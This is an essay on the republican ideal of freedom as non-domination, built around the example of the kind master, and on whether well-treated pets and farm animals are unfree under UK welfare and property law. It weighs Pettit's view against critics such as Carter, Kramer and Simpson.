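# Freedom from Domination and the Keeping of Animals: Can a Kind Master Leave Anyone Free?

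## The republican idea of freedom and the example of the kind master

Republicanism is a tradition in political philosophy, unconnected with the American party, whose central value is freedom understood as having no master. Its present-day defenders call the opposite condition domination. A person is dominated when someone else has arbitrary power to interfere in their choices, meaning power that nothing reliably checks on behalf of the people it affects. Someone can live in great comfort and still be dominated. Philosophers developed the idea with slaves, wives, workers and the subjects of kings in mind, and some now use its premises to ask whether pets and farm animals in good homes are dominated too.

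### The slave whose master never interferes

The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a master who mostly leaves his slaves alone, although the law lets him treat them more or less as he pleases, including whipping them. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called the absence of actual interference "negative liberty". By that standard the slaves have a good deal of freedom, because their master rarely interferes with them.

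Republicans find that verdict hard to accept, and two of its consequences even harder. One is that the slaves of a kind master would be freer than the slaves of a brutal one. The other is that a slave who learned to stay on his master's good side would become freer as his master interfered less. Such a slave is certainly better off, but republicans argue that to make him freer, the laws and customs that give his master authority would have to change. Frederick Douglass, the American abolitionist and former slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

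Berlin pictured a free choice as a set of doors that must all be open, including those a person has no wish to go through. Otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Philip Pettit, who has done more than anyone to develop the republican theory, adds a doorkeeper in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024). The doorkeeper leaves every door open but can shut any of them at will, so whoever walks through does so with his permission. Pettit concludes that freedom has to be robust, meaning that a person's options must stay open whatever that person or anyone else happens to want. On this view, a slave can no more become free by charming his master than a prisoner can by changing his tastes. A critic can accept the point about the prisoner but resist the one about the slave, because the prisoner's door really is locked, and philosophers still dispute whether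 power that nobody uses takes any freedom away.

### From Rome to the republican revival

The republican vocabulary comes from Rome, where a *dominus* was a master, a *servus* a slave and a *liber* a free person, and *dominatio* was the slave's relation to the master. As Pettit recounts in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the law protected the free person's ability to make a standard range of choices, regardless of what others wished. A slave lacked this protection, however much latitude the master allowed.

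English writers took up the contrast and applied it to kings and colonies. Algernon Sidney, a seventeenth-century opponent of absolute monarchy, held that a man who serves "the best and gentlest man in the world" is a slave, just like one who serves the worst. A century later Richard Price argued that neither a person nor a community under the power of a master could be called free, "however equitably and kindly" the master behaved. In *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple* (2002), Pettit quotes both men as evidence that the kind master was a stock example in the republican tradition long before modern philosophers used it.

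Around the end of the eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham and William Paley replaced this idea of freedom with the less demanding one of non-interference, or negative liberty. On Pettit's account, which McBride summarises in *Freedom as non-domination* (2015), Bentham liked negative liberty because it required so little that servants could enjoy it as well as masters. Freedom from domination for everyone would have ended the relation of master and servant as people then knew it. McBride finds the real history more complicated, since John Locke, whom liberals also claim as their own, opposed arbitrary power too.

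The revival began in the 1980s with the historian Quentin Skinner. At first Skinner read the old republicans as valuing non-interference and believing that only active citizens of a free state could hope to keep it. After Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that what they really opposed was domination, Skinner mostly came to agree. In *Liberty before Liberalism* Skinner wrote that rulers with discretionary powers leave their subjects unfree even if they use those powers "with the tenderest regard" for everyone's liberties, because the subjects depend on the rulers' goodwill.

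### Pettit's three conditions

Under the 1997 definition, one party dominates another if it has arbitrary power to interfere with choices the other could otherwise make. The *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018) restates this definition and adds that having the power is enough, even if the powerful party never uses it. The kind master is an example of someone who has this power but does not use it.

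Domination requires a capacity to interfere. Interference is an intentional act that removes, replaces or penalises one of another individual's options, and Pettit also counts deceiving someone about an option. For example, an employer who can dismiss a worker for talking politics might relax at election time and let everyone say what they like. The worker then speaks freely in one sense, but only by permission, and Pettit calls this latitude rather than liberty. For domination to exist, the power must already exist and its holder must know about it. The possibility that a future employer might acquire such a power is worth worrying about, but it is not yet domination.

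The power must also be arbitrary. On Pettit's 1997 account, interference escapes this description insofar as it is "forced to track" what is good for the person on the receiving end, as that person sees it. To see why the word "forced" matters, suppose that two decent landlords have never evicted anyone. The first may evict his tenant whenever he likes, while the second must persuade a tribunal, where the tenant can answer him. Even if their tenants lead identical lives for twenty years, only the first landlord has arbitrary power over his tenant.

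Finally, the choice has to be one that the weaker party could otherwise make. A woman confined to bed by illness cannot take a walk, so a neighbour who could lock the garden gate does not dominate her in that choice. On Pettit's account, she is not a candidate for freedom in that choice until she recovers the ability to walk. But her illness may leave all the choices she can still make at the mercy of whoever brings her meals, and Pettit lists infirmity and poverty among the conditions that expose people to domination.

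### Where domination and interference come apart

The definition allows either evil to occur without the other. Pettit sets out four combinations, which a few familiar cases can illustrate.

| | No interference | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| **No domination** | A citizen whom the law protects and otherwise leaves alone | A citizen under a fair law whose makers answer to her and her fellows |
| **Domination** | A slave with a kind master | The victim of an assault |

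The kind master belongs in the lower left cell. The upper right one is less obvious, because law interferes with people by attaching penalties to things they might want to do. Republicans reply that the source of the penalty matters. If the people who live under a law share control over those who make it, nobody is their master in that respect. A law against dismissing staff on a whim takes away one of an employer's options, along with the employer's arbitrary power over them.

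Pettit gives a domestic example of interference without domination. Andrea, who wants to drink less, gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice. When she pleads for it sooner and Bob refuses, he interferes with her choice but does not dominate her, because he is acting on her instructions.

Even a fair law limits freedom in one respect, by narrowing the range of choices in which people can enjoy their independence. Pettit says such a law only "conditions" freedom, whereas domination "compromises" it. Skinner takes republican freedom to require the absence of both domination and interference and, as Pettit reads him, ranks the two evils equally. Pettit thinks domination without interference is worse than interference without domination. His main evidence is that the old writers scorned gentle masters and hardly ever complained about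 fair laws. That is good evidence about what Sidney and Price believed, but it does not settle which evil is worse. Non-interference also seems to have some value of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary community that regulates life down to the tiniest detail, always by known and non-arbitrary rules. Few people would want to join it, because its members have almost no choices, even though they have no master.

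### Why Pettit now writes "uncontrolled"

"Arbitrary" was a risky word to build a definition on, since in ordinary English it suggests caprice. A government that persecuted a minority strictly by the rulebook would not be capricious, but its victims would be no freer. Pettit therefore switched to "uncontrolled" interference in *On the People's Terms* (2012). Readers disagree about how much this changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the switch only as a gain in clarity, while McBride sees a shift in emphasis from whether power serves people's interests to whether the people themselves control it. Without the word "forced", the earlier formula would not count the power of a benevolent dictator whose laws suited everybody as arbitrary, whereas the later one would count it as uncontrolled. Since "forced" was there from the start, the encyclopedia's reading seems closer to what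 Pettit intended, but the new wording raises more sharply the question of who has to do the controlling, on which republicans disagree.

Both terms are descriptive. Pettit, who still sometimes uses "arbitrary", explains it as "unchecked" and warns against confusing an arbitrary power of interference with a power of arbitrary interference, where "arbitrary" means wrongful. A master who would only ever act rightly still has arbitrary power if nothing makes him act rightly. The distinction also keeps the definition from being circular, because if "arbitrary" meant "unjust", one would have to settle what justice requires before one could say who was free.

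### Goodwill and paternalism

Suppose Bob begins to keep the key longer than Andrea asked because he thinks drink is bad for her. Even if he is right, he dominates her, because he has taken over the decision about when the cupboard opens. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, sets out this consequence of Pettit's view and quotes the principle behind it, that freedom requires independence of the will of others, "even the goodwill of others".

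Moral conviction is no more reliable a check than affection. Someone who believes it is wrong to interfere may still do so in a weak or malicious moment, so Pettit holds that only external checks can contain the power to interfere. Simpson, a critic of the theory, explains that Pettit cannot soften this requirement because, if good character were a sufficient check, the slave of a kind master would be free, and the theory's starting example would no longer support it.

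Prospect's *Book review Just Freedom by Philip Pettit* describes a gentler version of the case, which Pettit takes from the marriage of Nora and Torvald in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald has tremendous power over his wife and denies her nothing, yet Pettit considers Nora unfree. She would be unfree even if Torvald were embarrassed by his position, because Pettit holds that the power of husbands and employers counts even when they wish they did not have it. The remedy is to reduce the master's power, since improving his character would leave the relation unchanged.

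### More and less domination

Pettit holds that domination comes in degrees, rejecting Paley's complaint in 1785 that republicans made freedom all-or-nothing. Domination increases with how easily the powerful party can interfere, so an employer who can sack someone with a word dominates more than one who must risk a lawsuit. It also depends on how harsh the interference could be and how long the advantage lasts. A mugger in an empty street has only a brief advantage over his victim, whereas a husband under old-fashioned marriage law has power over his wife every day. Banning slave-owners from using the whip would therefore have made slaves somewhat less unfree, but only abolition could make them free.

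Pettit also lets the degree of domination depend on how agreeable the powerful party finds intrusion, which is in tension with the claim that goodwill makes no difference. A master who hates the thought of cruelty would seem to dominate a little less. The most likely way to resolve this tension is a qualification that Simpson records. Pettit accepts an inner obstacle as a real check if it disables a person, as a phobia does. Ordinary kindness would not qualify, because the master can drop it.

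### Cruelty, harm and inequality

Domination is therefore a separate complaint from cruelty. A cruel master holds the same legal power as a kind one but also causes suffering. Domination differs from harm too. An accident can harm a person as much as a robbery without putting them in anyone's power, and a person in someone's power may never be harmed. People can even be dominated without noticing. Pettit gives the case of someone who learns only afterwards that another person had the power to interfere in some of their important choices, and who was nonetheless unfree during that time.

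The line between domination and inequality is more contested. Pettit allows that one free citizen may travel by private plane while another cannot afford to, as long as the richer one gains no unchecked power over the poorer. Poverty becomes a republican concern when it forces people to depend on an exploitative employer or a stranger's charity. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argued in 2023 that this emphasis is misplaced, and that people really object to being made another person's inferior in slavery and caste. Pettit replies that these are two different complaints. Inferiority, as Kolodny describes it, can arise from a mere lack of regard, and it exists only where the parties register it in how they act or feel. Domination can exist without contempt and without anyone being aware of it. Because slavery is bad in so many ways, the example hardly helps in choosing between the two accounts.

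### The eyeball test

Nobody can be protected against every possible interference, so Pettit uses the "eyeball test" to judge how much protection is enough. People have enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to others because of their power to interfere. Local standards determine what counts as a good reason, and small penalties may not matter. The protection has to cover the basic liberties, meaning the choices people need to live well in their society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and changing jobs.

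The test does not depend on how people actually feel. A timid citizen passes even if he trembles before a neighbour who has no power over him, while a slave fails even if he is defiant enough to stare his master down. Pettit designed the test for a society of equals, and he considers a society free to the extent that it gives its members the standing to pass, "at least its adult, able-minded, relatively permanent residents".

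## The argument applied to well-kept pets and livestock

Some philosophers believe that the slave with a kind master has a counterpart in millions of comfortable homes. A dog may eat well, sleep on the sofa and never hear a harsh word, but the people who give her this life could end it tomorrow. The complaint on her behalf concerns keepers, meaning the humans, households and businesses that have lasting control over an animal's life. It runs as follows:

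1. Anyone under another's arbitrary power is unfree, even if nobody ever uses that power.
2. Animals can be unfree in this sense, and they have an interest in not being so.
3. Keepers have arbitrary power over even the best-treated animals.
4. Nothing justifies creating this power or maintaining it.
5. Therefore benevolent keeping wrongs the animals, even though it meets their needs and the keeper means to benefit them.

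The first three premises would show only that well-kept animals are unfree. A small child is also under her parents' power, and few people think this alone wrongs her, so the argument needs the fourth premise to show that being unfree wrongs the animals.

The next section covers whether unused power makes anyone unfree, and the one after it covers whether animals have an interest in being free of such power. Two more cover whether anyone can check keepers on the animals' behalf, in which case the keepers' power would not be arbitrary, and whether the animals' dependence justifies that power. All these questions depend on what keepers can do to their animals, which is largely a matter of fact and law.

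### Philosophers who make the argument

In *La defensa dels animals*, Eze Paez (2025), a philosopher at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, urges the Catalan left to adopt the emancipation of animals as a civil rights cause. Farms in Catalonia, which has about eight million people, killed more than 225 million animals in 2023. Paez recognises that a fortunate minority of domesticated animals live as household companions or in sanctuaries, and that they owe their better lives to the affection of their carers. Paez applies the argument to these animals too, because their legal owners and human institutions control them, they cannot resist, and hardly any law or social norm obliges humans to consider their interests. Paez likens their civil status to slavery.

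Paez's remedy is a "shield" of basic rights, so that the essentials of an animal's life would not depend on the kindness of particular people. It would include rights to life, against physical and psychological torture and against confinement, along with some positive rights, such as a right to health. Paez leaves out freedom of speech and religion, because animals cannot make the decisions that these freedoms protect. Governments would also have to change. Paez says that public policy now takes account of animals only when the official in charge happens to care about them, and that this is another form of domination.

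Paez goes further and argues that wild animals are at humanity's mercy, even where people leave them alone out of compassion or respect for nature. If so, ending the keeping of animals would not by itself free them, since a stray dog is still at the mercy of anyone who can catch her. Keepers have more lasting power over their animals than other people do and can use it more easily, and Pettit says both make domination worse.

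Valéry Giroux and Carl Saucier-Bouffard, whom Paez cites, reached a similar position in 2018 by examining property law. Western legal systems treat animals as property, so they give them no rights of their own. Recent protective laws have not changed this, because none makes an animal a legal person. Giroux and Saucier-Bouffard argue that control based on property rights and domination is ethically unacceptable, and that the best protection against it would be to make all sentient beings, those capable of good and bad experiences, legal persons. They want to abolish every form of exploitation, but they accept that humans may sometimes control animals legitimately, so they need not object when someone holds a struggling cat still for an injection.

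Two other republicans, Allen and von Essen, argue in *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination* for liberating animals from human domination "and not from humanity per se". They imagine people and animals cooperating in a single political community. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument against keeping animals as people now do and still hope to live with a dog on other terms.

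### What a keeper decides

In *Pets, Power and Legitimacy*, Healey and Pepper (2025) report that the UK has 10.6 million pet dogs and 10.8 million pet cats, compared with 14.4 million children under eighteen. They argue that nothing, including the animals' dependence, justifies the power people have over pets. They note that a keeper decides where a pet sleeps, what it eats, and when and where it may relieve itself. The keeper also controls how much exercise and play it gets, whether it breeds and raises its young, whether it sees a vet and whether it lives. Pets rarely choose to join a household and have no practical way of leaving.

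Keepers exercise some of this power through cages, leads, harnesses and muzzles, and some through training. Healey and Pepper call the second kind educative power. A keeper who has trained an animal well seldom needs to use force. If a puppy learns never to go through the garden gate, for example, her owner can leave it open when she is grown. She resembles Berlin's contented prisoner, except that her owner taught her to accept her confinement.

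The law even requires keepers to exercise control. In the UK it is an offence to let a dog be dangerously out of control anywhere, including at home, and local orders can require owners to keep dogs off farmland and out of children's play areas. An owner who is uneasy about being a master cannot simply give up the role, any more than Torvald could in Ibsen's play. Letting the dog go would in most cases be an offence too.

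Farmers make the same decisions for whole flocks and herds, usually for commercial reasons. They choose the breed and decide when the animals reproduce and when each one goes to slaughter.

### How far welfare law limits the keeper

The main British statute is the *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, which applies to vertebrates other than humans. It makes it an offence to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering, to poison it or to make it fight. Section 9 also requires anyone responsible for an animal, which always includes its owner, to take reasonable steps to meet its needs "to the extent required by good practice". Those needs include a suitable environment and diet, the ability to behave normally, company or solitude if the animal requires it, and protection from pain, suffering, injury and disease.

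These duties carry criminal penalties, so Paez's remark that the law hardly obliges anyone to consider animals is too strong for Britain. But the duties still leave most decisions to the keeper.

| Decision | What the law requires | What the keeper still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Food | A suitable diet | Which food to give, and when |
| Movement | A suitable environment and the ability to behave normally | When the animal goes out, and where |
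| Company | Housing with or apart from other animals, according to its needs | Which animals and people it lives with, and for how long |
| Breeding | No surgery without a medical reason, except procedures that regulations permit | Whether the animal has young, and whether they stay with it |
| Medical care | Protection from pain, injury and disease | Which treatment to pay for, or whether to have the animal killed instead |
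| Sale | No sale to a buyer who appears to be under sixteen | Whether to sell, and to which adult |
| Death | An appropriate and humane method | Whether to kill the animal, and when |

Death is the most striking case. A family moving abroad may have a healthy dog painlessly killed, but may not leave her behind in the woods. The *Animal Welfare Act 2006* exempts "the destruction of an animal in an appropriate and humane manner" from its sections on suffering and on welfare. According to the Act's official notes, killing an animal is not in itself inconsistent with the duty to ensure its welfare. Scotland's separate Act makes a similar exception but, as the Scottish Government's *Prevention of harm* points out, does not define "appropriate and humane". Under the English Act, according to its notes, a keeper commits an offence by abandoning an animal without taking reasonable steps to ensure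 that it can fend for itself.

Property law also does not protect the dog's life against her owner. According to *Analysing the Arguments For*, an article on animal law, someone who kills another person's animal may be criminally or civilly liable even if the animal did not suffer. But property law has no effect when the owner kills the animal or consents to its killing.

The welfare duty depends partly on what the keeper wants the animal for. Under section 9, courts deciding what was reasonable must consider any lawful purpose for which someone keeps the animal. According to the notes, some lawful practices prevent keepers from meeting every need on the list. A lawful purpose is only one factor and does not guarantee an acquittal. Even so, this protection is unusual, since a housing law on the same pattern would make a tenant's entitlement to heating depend partly on the landlord's purpose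 for the tenant.

Enforcement allows keepers some further leeway. An inspector who thinks a keeper is failing in the welfare duty may serve an improvement notice stating what the keeper must do and by when. Nobody can prosecute the keeper for that failure before the deadline, or at all if the keeper takes the required steps in time. Official codes of practice give more detailed guidance. Breaching a code is not itself an offence, although a court may treat the breach as evidence of an offence.

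England has additional rules for farm animals. *The Welfare of Farmed Animals (England) Regulations 2007*, as first made, require establishments with 350 or more laying hens to give each uncaged hen at least 10 centimetres of straight feeding trough or 4 centimetres of circular trough, and to provide one nest for every seven birds. Keepers must also record any medicines they give and the number of dead birds they find at each inspection, a requirement that also appears in the later revised text. A farmer can meet all these requirements and still decide when the hens will die.

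The reforms now under discussion would not change who makes that decision. The British government is considering a ban on new enriched colony cages, the larger, furnished kind, from January 2027 and an end to existing ones by January 2032. These were still proposals in October, according to FarmingUK's *British egg farmers face cheaper import threat under proposed cage ban* (2026). A leaked European Commission plan would give EU producers until 2040 to abandon cages, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). Moving a hen from a cage to a barn may greatly improve her life, and it gives her more choice about where to walk and perch. It also reduces domination by taking one option away from the farmer, but it doesn't end domination, just as banning the whip would not end a slave-owner's power over a slave.

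### A dog, a hen and a horse

Imagine a spaniel whose owners adore her. They walk her twice a day and have spent a lot on her teeth. Tomorrow they could switch her to a different suitable food, end her friendship with the dog next door, have her neutered, or sell her to any willing adult. They could ask a vet to kill her, and if the vet refused they could ask another. None of this would carry a penalty, provided they met her welfare needs and any killing was humane. They could not lawfully starve her, beat her or dock her tail for appearance.

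The spaniel's owners will say, truthfully, that they would never give her up. On Pettit's account this makes no difference, because nothing except their own affection stops them. Someone who finds that absurd is disputing whether unused power matters, and the spaniel's comfortable life is not evidence for either side.

But the spaniel differs from the slave whose master leaves him alone, because her owners interfere with her all the time. They put her on a lead when she wants to run and pull her away from chicken bones in the street. Most of this is for her own good, as it was for Andrea's when Bob kept her key too long. Her owners leave only their gravest powers unused, the powers to sell her and to kill her. So the case against keeping her does not depend entirely on unused power, although the kindest keepers leave most of their power unused.

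A hen on a high-welfare farm is in a different position. Suppose she has an outdoor range, plenty of litter to scratch in and more nest space than the regulations require. The farmer could still sell the flock or send it to slaughter tomorrow. He could even order new colony cages, since the ban on installing them is still a proposal. If he kept the birds indoors, he might lose the right to sell their eggs as free-range, and a supermarket might cancel its contract. These risks make it harder for him to worsen the hens' lives, so he dominates them somewhat less if domination comes in degrees. But his promises are to the people who buy the eggs, and if they stopped caring about range and litter, the pressure on him would disappear.

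The hen is also a less pure example of benevolent keeping than the spaniel, because such keeping must be meant to benefit the animal, and most farmers keep hens for eggs, however much they like them. The farmer will also almost certainly use the power to kill her once she lays too few eggs to pay for her feed. A critic can therefore object to her slaughter without any theory of domination. Three retired hens in a back garden, whose owner means to let them die of old age, would be a better test.

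The third case comes from Pettit's *Enjoying freedom of will and freedom of status*, which returns to Nora, whose husband gives her free rein, and takes the phrase literally. A horse may go where it likes while the reins are slack, but the rider is still in the saddle and can pull on them at any moment. Pettit concludes that "free rein is not freedom". Shand (2014), reviewing Pettit's book *Just Freedom*, describes the same image there. The rider could turn the horse round in a second. If he also owns it, he could sell it or have it humanely killed, and the law would protect him as it protects the spaniel's owners.

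Pettit uses the horse to explain why a woman is unfree, and he draws no conclusion about horses. Critics of animal keeping can still use the comparison, because it requires a horse that wants to go somewhere. A cart rolling downhill with nobody at the brake would not illustrate the point, since a cart has no wishes for a driver to permit or frustrate. Anyone who finds the image apt already accepts that an animal can do as it wishes with someone else's permission. They need not accept that the horse has an interest in being without a rider, and this is the claim for which the argument most needs support. The image also slightly understates what the rider imposes on the horse, which carries him and has a bit in its mouth even when the reins are slack.

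### Suffering, killing and ownership

Most objections to keeping animals concern their suffering. Someone who objects only to suffering would not object to how the spaniel's owners keep her, because she is happy. In *Just Hierarchy*, the political theorists Daniel Bell and Wang Pei defend roughly this position, which they call "subordination without cruelty". They hold that humans may subordinate and use animals as long as they are not cruel. *Is Daniel a Monster?* (Ebert, Giroux and colleagues, 2022) disputes this thesis. A republican critic would say that Bell and Wang have addressed only one complaint, since every animal would still have a master, though a gentler one, if cruelty were abolished.

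The objection to domination is separate from the objection to killing. A law against killing healthy pets would save some animals' lives and take one grave power away from every owner. The spaniel would then be less dominated, even if her owners had never thought of killing her. But they could still sell her, confine her within limits and decide whether she had puppies, so the objection to domination would still apply, though less strongly. The objection to killing concerns only the animals that people actually kill, so it would not apply to the spaniel if she died in her sleep at fifteen.

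The complaint about domination is most easily confused with the one about property. The American legal scholar Gary Francione has argued for some thirty years that people should abolish the use of animals as resources rather than just regulate it, because it treats them as things. In *Is the Domestication of Animals Morally Justifiable?* he compares a dog to a car. He says the law will protect your choice to treat your dog as one of the family, just as it protects your choice to change your car's oil every thousand miles. It will also protect your choice to keep her outside as a guard dog, with minimal food and shelter and no affection. Francione is describing the United States. In England, Section 9 would make the second choice riskier, although a court would have to take the dog's work as a guard into account.

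Some campaigners want the law to call owners "guardians". Francione thinks the change is meaningless, because someone who may take a dog to be killed has the same power over her under either name. A republican should agree, but the same reasoning counts against treating ownership as the root of the problem. If Parliament abolished property in dogs but gave registered guardians all the powers that owners have now, dogs would be exactly as dominated as before. Suppose instead that Parliament kept ownership but required owners to persuade a tribunal, with someone arguing for the dog, before they could sell her or have her killed. Owners would then have less arbitrary power over their dogs, even though the dogs would still be property.

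Property is therefore one common way of giving a keeper power, and what the law lets an owner do matters more than the word "owner". Healey and Pepper usually write "guardian" to show that they are objecting to more than property status, but they add that their argument does not depend on the label. Giroux and Saucier-Bouffard give legal status more importance because they think an animal must become a person in law before it can have the most fundamental rights. Paez also thinks a change of status is worthwhile if rights come with it. Paez suggests starting with dogs, cats and other companion animals, because many people already find it senseless to treat them as property, and then extending the model to other species if it works. Such a change would remove some of the powers in the table above, which a new label alone would not do.

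Francione would not be satisfied even then. He imagines a world where nobody owns dogs, people treat them much as they treat children, and nobody may kill one except to end great and incurable suffering. He thinks breeding more of them would still be wrong, because humans have made domesticated animals permanently dependent on them for everything that matters in their lives. Francione and his partner live with five rescued dogs and clearly love them. Yet he writes that they would not let the last two dogs in the universe breed, even if every puppy were sure of an equally loving home. He objects to the dependence itself, so no check on the owners could meet his objection. A republican who objects only to arbitrary power would first ask whether anything could hold the puppies' keepers to account.

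## Whether power that is never used makes anyone unfree

The spaniel's owners could sell her or have her killed, but they will almost certainly never do either. The argument's first premise is that these unused powers still make her unfree. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two defenders of negative liberty, reject that premise as a general claim about freedom. They think one person's power over another reduces the other's freedom mainly by making interference more likely.

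### The gentle giant

Kramer imagines a giant who could overpower everyone around him but lives as a recluse, foraging and meditating. As Simpson describes the case, Kramer accepts that the giant dominates his neighbours but denies that he makes them less free. They can go wherever they like, and there is almost no chance that he will stop them. Anyone who thinks his arrival made them less free has to explain what they can no longer do.

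Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, sets out the theory behind this verdict. You are unfree to do something only if someone else makes it physically impossible. You therefore either have a particular freedom or lack it, but your overall freedom comes in degrees because it depends on how many combinations of actions are open to you. A highwayman who demands your money or your life leaves you free to keep your money and free to go on living, but not to do both. The more likely someone is to block such combinations, the less overall freedom you have.

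Carter and Kramer can use this measure to answer one of Pettit's main complaints, that on the negative view of liberty a slave can become freer by flattering his master. In Kramer's example, a large bully named Barry stops Ernest from eating an apple until Ernest has spent some time flattering him. The flattery gives Ernest no new freedom, because he could always have eaten the apple later by grovelling first. But he can never both eat it and avoid grovelling, and losing that combination reduces his overall freedom. A dog whose owner opens the garden door only when she begs is in much the same position.

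Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, concludes that the two theories give nearly the same answers about who is freer than whom, because domination and interference usually go together. *Freedom and Actual Interference* quotes Carter's view that, for people under domination, "the probability of their suffering constraints is always greater", other things being equal. Carter is describing how the world usually works and does not say that the two definitions mean the same thing. The definitions give different answers when someone has great power and hardly any inclination to use it, like the giant or a devoted dog owner.

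### Why republicans want more than good odds

Pettit replies that people under someone's power have two separate reasons for concern. One is that they may suffer interference, which matters more the likelier it is. The other is that somebody already has power over them, which matters however unlikely interference becomes. The giant's neighbours have both reasons, because he is able to crush them now. Neighbours of an ordinary boy who might one day grow into a giant would have only the first, because he does not yet have that power.

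This is why Pettit asks for protection that would survive a change of mind. Interference must be "inaccessible" to the powerful, not just unlikely. Moen points out that Pettit and Skinner want only to ensure that nobody can interfere with impunity. The word "inaccessible" suggests a stricter standard, that interference be impossible, which no society could meet. A burglar can still break into a house with good locks in a town with good police, but he will probably be punished.

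The best evidence for a second reason is how people behave around the powerful. A tenant whose landlord can evict her at will may laugh at his jokes for years, even if he has never evicted anybody. But Carter and Kramer can count this as a loss of freedom too, because she can't both keep her home and be rude to him. To show that power takes away freedom by itself, republicans need a case in which it changes neither the odds of interference nor anybody's behaviour. It is much less obvious that anyone has lost anything in such a case. Simpson notices that even the wording affects people's judgement. "She will not interfere, but she could" sounds like a complaint, while "She could interfere, but she will not" sounds like reassurance.

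### Two dogs with the same risk

An example with made-up numbers can show how the two views differ. Bess and Fern are dogs in different countries, and each has a 1% chance every year that her keeper will abandon her.

Bess's country has no law against abandonment. Her keeper is very fond of her, but each year there is a 2% chance that he will stop caring about her, perhaps because of a new baby or a new partner. If he does, there is a 50% chance that he will abandon her, so her risk of being abandoned is 1% a year. Fern's keeper has never cared about her and would happily leave her in the woods tomorrow, but her country has a well-enforced law against abandonment, and there is only a 1% chance each year that he will risk breaking it.

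| | Bess | Fern |
|---|---|---|
| What protects her | Her keeper's affection | A well-enforced law |
| Yearly chance of abandonment | 1% | 1% |
| Chance in a year when her keeper does not care about her | 50% | 1% |
| Probability view | As free as Fern in this respect | As free as Bess in this respect |
| Republican view | Dominated in this respect | Much less dominated in this respect |

If the yearly risk stays the same, each dog has a little under a 10% chance of being abandoned within ten years. Carter and Kramer would therefore rank them equally. A republican would look at the third row, because Bess, unlike Fern, would lose her safety if her keeper changed his mind.

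But Fern's safety also depends on what other people want. Police officers could stop enforcing the law, and voters could elect a government that repeals it. Moen raises this problem about people. Their legal protection relies on officials, who behave well partly because of social norms, and norms change. A republican can answer that Fern's keeper cannot repeal the law by himself, and that anyone who wanted to would have to persuade many others in public. That is an advantage, but it is also a reason to expect the law to last, so the probability view can account for it.

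It is harder to say how much the difference between the two arrangements matters to the dogs. Bess probably has the better life, since her keeper loves her. But suppose Fern's keeper hides his indifference so well that both dogs get the same walks, food and attention. A woman with Fern's legal protection could learn about it, make plans that relied on it and stop worrying about her husband's moods. Fern will never know about the law, and she will try to please her keeper whether or not it exists. Pettit holds that people can be dominated without knowing it, so Fern's ignorance does not show that she and Bess are equally free. It does mean that she misses many of the benefits that make legal protection valuable to a person.

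Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, defends a middle position, that domination lowers the quality of someone's freedom but not its quantity. This fits the woman's case well, because she could do more with her options if she knew that nobody could withdraw them on a whim. To apply it to Bess, we would have to show that her walks are worth less to her because her keeper could change his mind.

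Someone choosing a home for a dog would still have good reasons to prefer a country with the law. Nobody can measure a keeper's affection precisely, and keepers are poor judges of how long their own will last. A keeper who stops caring about his dog may expose her to several dangers at once, including neglect. The law also protects every dog in the country, including those whose keepers never liked them. But these reasons all concern what is likely to happen to the dogs, so Carter and Kramer can accept them. Once the odds are equal, Fern seems to gain nothing from the law unless being at someone's mercy is bad for a dog in itself, and the argument against benevolent keeping cannot simply assume that it is.

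### Simpson's argument that nobody could be free

The republican standard may also be impossible to meet, even for people. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could alone. One master is ready to attack, but the other two are kind and refuse to help. The slave clearly depends on their kindness. Simpson then supposes that all three masters are kind. The slave is now safer, but he would still have reason to stay on good terms with them, and only their goodwill keeps them from joining forces. Simpson argues that if goodwill cannot free a slave who has one kind master, having three kind masters cannot free him either.

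Simpson's real-life version is a Dalit, a member of a group at the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a well that the upper castes also use. Mobs lynched Dalits for this within living memory. Simpson supposes that everyone in the village has since come to reject caste, so the man fills his bucket without thinking of danger. The villagers could still attack him together if they changed their minds. On Pettit's principle that goodwill is not enough, he is no freer than the slave.

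The obvious remedy is a state that punishes attackers. But a state can dominate people too, and Pettit relies on its citizens to restrain it through votes, protests and, as a last resort, revolution. Simpson objects that people strong enough to restrain a government together are also strong enough to crush any one of them. If they have this joint power, they dominate each individual, and if they lack it, the state does, so only a hermit could escape domination. On this argument, a dog would be unfree even without a keeper, and the keeper would be unfree too.

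One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that only a single agent can dominate anyone. Simpson discusses a test that Niko Kolodny devised for this idea. A person counts as a dominator if the interference would happen when that person decided to interfere and everyone else's intentions stayed the same. None of the three kind masters would pass this test. Simpson thinks it misses powers that people hold together. Holidaymakers on a beach who see a swimmer in trouble may be able to save him by forming a human chain, though none of them could do it alone. They have this power even before anyone links arms.

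Pettit accepts that groups can dominate, but only if their members know they can count on one another. A stranger who walks into a café full of hostile racists is in their power if each customer knows the others would back him up. Pettit thinks citizens who restrain a government are different. They act as a team with a few ready-made plans, such as voting an official out or challenging a law in court, and none of these is a plan for persecuting somebody. Similarly, following the rules of the road lets drivers avoid collisions together but does not give them any joint ability to attack cyclists. Kolodny objects that if the people just stopped restraining the state, it would do the persecuting for them. Pettit answers that having a plan to restrain the state does not mean having a plan to stop restraining it.

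The comparison with drivers is convincing for a whole country, where millions of strangers would have to coordinate, but less convincing for a village. Each villager knows that the others would not join an attack on the man at the well, but only because they have come to respect him. Pettit can say that their refusal is an external obstacle for any one villager who turns against the man, but the man's freedom then depends on his neighbours' moral convictions. It also seems to follow that a slave can be free under three kind masters who need one another's help but not under one who can act alone. Republicans can accept this, but they can no longer say that goodwill never helps to make people free.

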